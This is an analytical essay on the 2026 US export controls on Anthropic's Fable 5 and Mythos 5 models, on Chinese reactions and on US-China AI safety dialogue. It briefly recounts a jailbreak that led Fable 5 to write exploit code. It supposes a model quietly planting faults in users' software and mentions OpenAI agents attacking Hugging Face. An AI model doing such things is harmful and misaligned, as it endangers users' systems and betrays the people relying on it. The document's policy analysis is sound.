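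The concern was apparently hacking. Researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order did not deny Chinese intelligence anything this jailbreak revealed. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check it.

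Officials may have worried about more than this one demonstration. A US official told Axios that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its national security systems, which might take weeks (relayed in Bao Yilong, *上线仅四日就遭下架，Fable 5和Mythos 5被美政府列出口管制*, "Pulled only four days after launch"). *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had already got into Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company.

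Kessler defended the order before a House committee in July, saying it "was based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, assesses models. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

By then the department had lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the remaining controls ended on 30 June. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

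Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked "to ensure alignment across the US Government and strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. By "alignment" he evidently meant agreement between departments, not the alignment of AI systems.

### Whether this was a safety measure

The June order seems to have been the first US export control in force to be based on what a particular AI model could do. BIS never enforced its January 2025 control on model weights, which used the amount of computing in training as the measure of danger, whereas the June order followed a demonstration.

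It also went further in law than earlier BIS controls, which Mayer Brown observes had covered a model's weights but not access to the model. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the weights, and BIS had long advised companies that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

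The danger was that people would misuse Fable 5, and nobody in the government suggested that the model was pursuing aims of its own. If it had been, for example by quietly planting faults in its users' software, their nationality would not have mattered, and the order would have had to cover Americans too. Because the order covered only foreign users, an American criminal could still use the jailbreak until Anthropic turned the model off for its own practical reasons. The order therefore fits the fear of foreign intelligence services best, and it overlaps with the advocates' concern about catastrophic misuse.

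It passes one test that the chip rules failed, because it required an American developer to stop selling its best product. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was referring to companies that did not follow the President's executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. The threat of an export control thus pressures companies to accept safety testing at home, although officials wanted the tests mainly for cyber and national security risks.

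Another explanation is that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which the Pentagon had named a supply-chain risk in March. This explanation is weaker because the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Hostility may still have affected the choice of method, since Anthropic received a legal order rather than a request.

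Hoefer asks whether the government means to control only models that would give an adversary new abilities, or any model with a sensitive ability. Going by Anthropic's evidence, the June order makes sense only under the second policy, which could cover almost every advanced model. Hoefer thinks that policy is worth considering, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, and waiting for proof may mean acting too late. It is also much easier to administer, since officials wouldn't need to know what every other model can do.

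Four House members from both parties raised the same problem in an 18 June letter to Lutnick, published by Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked what evidence showed a risk of military intelligence use, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, and what would lead the department to lift the order. They wanted to protect national security and preserve "America's leadership" in AI, and did not mention loss of control.

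A government with purely commercial motives would not have issued this order, which cut off foreign customers and gave competitors a chance to win them. The next day Z.ai, as Zhipu is now known abroad, released a new model and advertised that anyone in any country could download it. Containing China is also a poor explanation for a ban that covered Britons, Canadians and some of Anthropic's own engineers.

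### Chinese reactions

The order gave Chinese commentators an example of a US restriction based on a model's dangerous abilities. Three days later, Du Hengfeng of the National Business Daily wrote that the United States was acting "in the name of regulation" (借监管之名) to keep the best AI at home. In *美国禁止出口最先进大模型，实质是一场"AI技术圈地运动"* ("The US ban on exporting the most advanced models is really an 'AI enclosure movement'"), Du compared the US government to landlords who fenced off common land.

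Du's argument is closer to the pretext argument than most earlier Chinese criticism, because it claims that a specific reason about risk hides a different aim. Du's main evidence is that the Pentagon and other agencies kept full use of the models. If they did, that would be weak evidence, because a government that feared foreign spies would also want to keep using the models itself. The argument weakened further when Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, since a government trying to monopolise the technology would be unlikely to allow access again so soon. The argument remains more plausible for Mythos 5, which returned first to a set of American organisations.

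A commentary on the business site Huxiu, *美国出口管制首次针对AI模型* (2026) ("US export controls target AI models for the first time"), takes the American reason more seriously. It compares Fable 5 to enriched uranium. Governments leave ordinary ore alone but guard uranium once it is enriched. Likewise, nobody controls skills that are spread among thousands of engineers, but a model that offers all of them in reply to one request can be a threat. The commentary expects companies outside the United States to prefer slightly weaker open models that no foreign government can switch off, but it does not conclude that Washington was lying.

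In the China Daily article *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, Wang Dong and Zhang Xueyu (2026) wrote that such controls echoed Cold War tactics and called them "both naive and futile". Their criticism is mostly that the controls will fail. The state news agency Xinhua reported the end of the restrictions without comment.

In *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University focus more on Anthropic's motives than on Washington's. On 11 June, the day before the order, Amodei had published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for compulsory testing of advanced models and government power to block unsafe ones. Yao and Guo argue that such tests would add little to Anthropic's work, because it already does them, but would burden smaller competitors. They also note that he wanted to ban fully autonomous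 weapons only for domestic use, and infer that his idea of safety covers only the United States.

Yet Yao and Guo write that safety and commercial interests "can reinforce each other", and they don't call the safety claims false. Their account is better than the pretext argument because a company can believe in a rule that also profits it. They see the order as a warning to companies that tie themselves to national strategy, since Anthropic had supported Washington's competition with China and still lost access to its customers. That outcome also makes it harder to treat the company and the government as partners in a single plan.

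### The refusal of Mythos to China

Anthropic had already limited Mythos to selected partners and governments before the US government stepped in, because others might misuse it. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li Yan (2026) of CICIR called this "an exclusive AI club" and an escalation of technological containment. Li wrote on 4 June, before the government acted, and so was criticizing a private company's decision rather than an export control.

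A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to the model at a closed meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, according to Telecom Live's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays The New York Times. Anthropic refused. The request alarmed National Security Council officials, and US officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved it.

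Anthropic's refusal alone does not show hostility to China, because the company was refusing nearly everyone. A model that finds unknown flaws in banking software is also an obvious thing to keep from a rival's intelligence services, so the military and misuse reasons are both consistent with the refusal. Chinese banks and hospitals that run the same software as Western ones would be a harder case for Anthropic, because they need to repair the same flaws. Someone who cared only about preventing catastrophes would want them to have the repairs quickly, even if they never got the model.

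### Congress and BIS after the order

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would give BIS explicit power to regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power, though Lutnick had assumed he already had it. Officials could use such a law either to stop the Chinese armed forces from renting American chips or to keep a dangerous model from terrorists, so passing it would not settle the question of motive.

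By July BIS had added no organisation to its Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to CSIS figures cited by S&P Global. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He was also asking for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, so BIS was not giving up on its existing controls. But a government set on holding back Chinese industry as a whole would probably have kept adding Chinese companies to the list.

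The November 2026 rule on data centres went in the other direction. It restricts large Chinese customers whether their work is military or civilian. It does little for alignment, because a careless developer with a British parent company can still rent as many chips as it can pay for. American chipmakers also lose some sales because of it. The rule fits the military reason if officials still believe they can't separate Chinese companies from the Chinese armed forces. If officials have stopped trying to separate them, the rule fits containment. In January, however, BIS was willing to try to do so for H200 buyers inside China.

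## Whether calling controls a safety measure hinders cooperation with China

Many Americans who support chip controls because they fear an AI catastrophe also want to work with Chinese researchers to prevent one. Zilan Qian, a programme associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, thinks that calling the controls "AI safety" makes this cooperation harder. Unlike the pretext argument, hers doesn't require anyone to be insincere, because a researcher who believes the controls make the world safer can still alienate a Chinese colleague by saying so.

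### Qian's objection and a reply

Qian made her case in the essay *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*. According to a published reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, she described American AI researchers who told Chinese people about their work on export controls, or assumed that they approved of it. She asked why anyone would "so naturally think a person from China will help" with such research. She argued that the controls are not AI safety, and that Americans who confuse the two damage the cause of AI safety in China and make it harder to discuss other risks there. In *Bridge or Border*, an article for The Wire China, Qian argues more generally that forcing scientists to choose between the United States and China leaves the world less able to withstand shared threats.

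The reply comes from an American who works on export controls and agrees that these researchers are being foolish. According to the author, they reason that everyone wants to avoid an existential catastrophe, that the spread of advanced AI makes one more likely, and that the controls slow that spread, so everyone should support the controls. They overlook that the controls also determine who keeps the technology. The controls divide the world into "those with chips and those without", and people who agree that only a few should hold powerful AI can still disagree about who those few should be. Qian puts this bluntly as "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on their position.

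The author nevertheless thinks Qian draws the wrong conclusion. If the controls make a catastrophe less likely, they are a safety measure whether or not Chinese researchers welcome them, just as a quarantine protects public health even if the people inside it are furious. But the author and Qian are addressing slightly different questions. Washington could keep every control while American researchers changed how they talk about them, so Qian could be right about the label even if the author is right about the policy.

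The author would also stretch "AI safety" to cover harm that people do with AI, such as human rights abuses. That would turn some of the official reasons given in 2022 into safety reasons and make Qian's problem worse. A Chinese scientist invited to a meeting on AI safety could not tell whether the Americans wanted to discuss systems that escape human control or the Chinese government's treatment of its citizens.

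The author is fairly optimistic that controls and cooperation can go together, because different institutions usually handle them. The US government and RAND, an American research organisation, work on export controls, while METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Concordia AI, a safety group in Beijing, lead the engagement. A Chinese researcher who distrusts the US government and RAND can still trust METR and Concordia AI. The author ranks controls with "slightly hindered" engagement first, controls alone second and engagement alone last, and compares the first option to keeping nuclear weapons from other countries while helping them with reactor safety and waste. The comparison leaves out that most countries without nuclear weapons agreed by treaty not to acquire them, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, whereas China never agreed to the chip controls.

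The division of labour is also less clear than the author suggests. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) considers how American safety knowledge might help Chinese developers in ways the US doesn't want. They could use some of it to build systems that are no safer but are more efficient and need fewer of the restricted chips. More controllable AI would also be more useful in strategically important work. RAND notes that American policymakers had a similar worry about sharing the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons with Pakistan, which might then have kept its weapons at higher readiness. Anyone who accepts this argument, whatever institution they work for, will withhold some safety research from Chinese colleagues.

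### What Chinese participants complain about

Xiao (2026), the Tsinghua scholar who described safety as "fused" with national security, writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that both governments have begun to take the risks of advanced AI more seriously while trusting each other less. Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks, but it treats China's most advanced AI work as a strategic threat and keeps adding restrictions. Xiao considers the main obstacles to cooperation political rather than technical, and asks both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

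Xiao also asks for venues, online or in third countries, where researchers can disagree openly without worrying that attending will make later travel or academic exchanges harder. Xiao puts some of the blame on Beijing too, because it has not published a clear agenda for the talks, so Americans have chosen many of the topics.

Most of Xiao's grievances concern actions, such as threats of sanctions and limits on imports of Chinese robots. On the Chinese side, a national database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned the model internally. Xiao's objection to language is aimed at Americans who describe every development in AI as rivalry, while Qian's is aimed at those who present part of that rivalry as safety. Xiao's article is therefore good evidence that restrictions damage trust, but weak evidence on whether calling chip controls a safety measure does.

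In a September 2026 Bloomberg column, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke infers that Chinese officials, having watched Washington justify export controls by citing national security, fear that it will use AI safety the same way. In a July speech, Xi Jinping said he wanted AI to stay "always under human control" but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". The fear Thorbecke describes is close to what Qian's argument predicts, but the evidence for it is one media account's warning and a columnist's reading of official opinion.

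That summer, US officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions. BIS was also investigating whether Chinese companies had obtained advanced chips illegally. In a Reuters report carried by CTV News, analysts said the dispute could cause the planned AI dialogue to collapse. Triolo thought Chinese retaliation might "scuttle" both the dialogue and the September meeting between Trump and Xi, depending on how many companies Washington punished and how. The presidents met anyway and announced an agreement on AI.

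Industry observers told Reuters that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training, so they concentrate on making their models more capable. If that is right, chip controls may directly make Chinese models less safe, whatever Americans call the policy. It is hard to know by how much, since a laboratory with more chips might also use the extra ones to make its models more capable.

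### Chinese institutions working on catastrophic risk

A group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, when the controls had been in force for more than two years. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe it as China's self-declared counterpart to the British and American government AI safety institutes. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner. It chose to launch at a summit in Paris rather than in the United Nations bodies where China usually prefers to discuss such matters.

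CnAISDA mostly represents China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself, though members such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory do. Their tests cover both content the government dislikes and dangers familiar to Western researchers, such as a model helping someone make a dangerous chemical. Singer and his co-authors think the experts involved are genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government supports them largely because it wants a place in international discussions. They name three obstacles to working with the United States: the uncertain future of the American testing body, the Trump administration's preference for talking about opportunity, and hawkish attitudes in both countries. They do not list American descriptions of the chip controls as an obstacle, though the controls themselves may well contribute to the hawkishness.

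Americans have reasons for distrust too. One member of the association, the China Center for Information Industry Development, belongs to the industry ministry, coordinates the country's semiconductor association, and helps turn joint military and civilian innovations into products. An American official who worries about military-civil fusion would hesitate to share safety research with a network that includes the center, even though the network also includes some of the Chinese scientists most concerned about losing control of AI.

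These scientists started worrying without American encouragement. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes three of them. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence helped write a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence in 2021, a year before the first chip rule, and in 2023 signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety to improve as fast as capability. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. Many of these statements were speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so the speakers were unlikely to be trying to impress foreigners.

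Safety practice in Chinese companies has been more uneven. Thorbecke cites a Concordia AI count that found five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with at least one release over the past year. Concordia also found that Chinese researchers were publishing about 60 per cent more papers a month on frontier model safety in April 2026 than in June 2025. The American who replied to Qian says foreign engagement has had some success with company safety frameworks, but gives no example. The American also thinks it condescending to assume that Chinese companies would do nothing without Western help.

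Chinese readers also seem willing to listen to Americans who support the controls. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examines 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western texts on advanced AI, including Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. About 85 per cent took no position on the text they discussed. One popular account called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he wants to cut off China's supply of chips.

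Many of those readers, though, saw his warnings without his opinions about their government. Only 18 per cent of the Chinese sources on his essay mentioned competition between the two countries. The financial news site Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation that left out the paragraph singling out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The study therefore partly supports each side in the exchange. Amodei's support for export controls did not stop Chinese editors from publishing his ideas about safety, but those ideas may have spread well partly because the editors had removed the politics.

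### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

The Biden administration held an official AI dialogue with China in May 2024, when the chip rules of 2022 and 2023 were already in force. Shortly before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xiao (2026) wrote in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that more than two years had passed without another, and called AI one of the few remaining areas where the two countries could work together usefully. During the visit, Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks. The controls were in place throughout, so their existence alone cannot explain why the governments talked at some times and not at others.

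On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, ruled out discussing export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen. Less than a week later the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. Beijing thus accepted safety talks without any public concession on chips.

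The announcement also shows that the two governments can tolerate some differences in vocabulary. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue", but both described it in almost the same words, as a place to discuss "risks and benefits". The White House said that the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the Chinese text didn't use it. Neither government loses anything by disagreeing over "super intelligence", but if Beijing accepted that the chip embargo was a safety measure, it would be conceding that the embargo was partly for China's own good.

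PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) describes China's October proposal to restrict technology exports on national security grounds, which came while the talks were making progress. Beijing evidently did not think its own restrictions ruled out dialogue.

The November rule on data centres was an accidental test of Xiao's advice about timing. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The two leaders still agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (interview relayed in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

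None of this requires much of either government yet. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work. Two days before the summit, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the public statements still did not identify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026). The governments have shown that they can talk while the controls are in place, but not that they could agree to something harder, such as letting foreign inspectors into their data centres.

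### Controls, wording and other causes

Official dialogue grew in 2026 while the controls remained, which counts against the claim that controls make cooperation impossible. But it may have grown more slowly than it would have without them. Other events also brought the governments closer, including a trade truce and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which contained it with the help of a Chinese model. Nobody has measured what Chinese participants would have done without the controls, or if the same controls had been called something else.

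The effect of the name would be the easier one to measure. A university could invite 200 Chinese AI scientists to the same workshop, telling half of them that the organisers support chip controls as a safety measure and the other half that they support them for national security. If 30 people in the first group accepted and 40 in the second, the safety label would have reduced acceptances by a quarter compared with the national security label. The result would be weaker evidence about officials, who know what the controls do to Chinese companies whatever Americans call them.

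The evidence so far suggests that the controls and the threats of sanctions do more damage than the safety label, since Xiao and the analysts quoted by Reuters complain about the controls and the threats. The label probably matters most in conversations between individual researchers, where Qian encountered it. Researchers cannot offer each other chips or treaties, so they depend more on goodwill.

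### Ways to limit the damage

Separate institutions would help nongovernmental researchers more than governments. Thorbecke counts a dozen informal discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023, and organisers could keep people who work on export controls out of such meetings. The separation has already broken down in Washington, because Bessent, who proposed the incident channel, heads the Treasury, which helped write the November rule. Xiao notes that companies and universities have much of the knowledge about AI risk, while government has the authority to act on it. The Americans whom Chinese scientists trust most may therefore have the least power to change the controls.

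Speaking plainly about the controls does less harm to cooperation. The American who answered Qian advises colleagues to admit that export controls are political and create losers, to stop assuming that foreigners will support them, and to live in China if they can. An advocate could tell a Chinese colleague that the controls hold back Chinese developers, that she thinks they reduce the danger to everyone, and that she doesn't expect him to agree. This seems better than dropping the word "safety". An advocate who supports the controls for fear of a catastrophe, but cites only national security to Chinese colleagues, would be hiding her real reason, which is what people who make the pretext argument accuse Americans of doing. She should also be careful about how she justifies the policy. In the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with the head of Concordia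 AI, the host observes that Americans defend export controls with notions such as "China doesn't care about AI safety", which someone like Zhou Bowen could reasonably find offensive.

The reply to Qian also contains a compromise on the policy itself, in which the United States would stop selling chips to China but let Chinese companies rent plenty of computing power, with monitoring for dangerous work. The author admits Chinese companies would probably find this condescending. The author also doubts there is yet a clear safety need to hold back Chinese frontier models, since current ones seem well short of dangerous, but that doubt is harder to sustain after Anthropic's Mythos models. In November, however, BIS made such rentals harder.

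Under a more demanding proposal, BIS would license chips for a Chinese company that passed specified safety tests, and Congress would require American companies to pass the same tests. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, described part of this to Reuters as an ideal, with common standards for testing before release and red lines for the most advanced open models. Because the proposal would also burden American companies, it would give Chinese officials better evidence of a safety motive than any wording could. But Congress would have to act first, because Chinese models already undergo compulsory government safety and content reviews before release, while American companies can choose whether to submit theirs for testing.

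Officials who worry about the Chinese armed forces would still object to selling the chips. Thorbecke argues that governments should not trade access to chips for promises about risks that both countries share. A government that receives chips for being careful has a reason to threaten carelessness when it wants more. In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described Washington as torn between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, and expected something in between. Such deals could include safety conditions, but the H200 deal did not.
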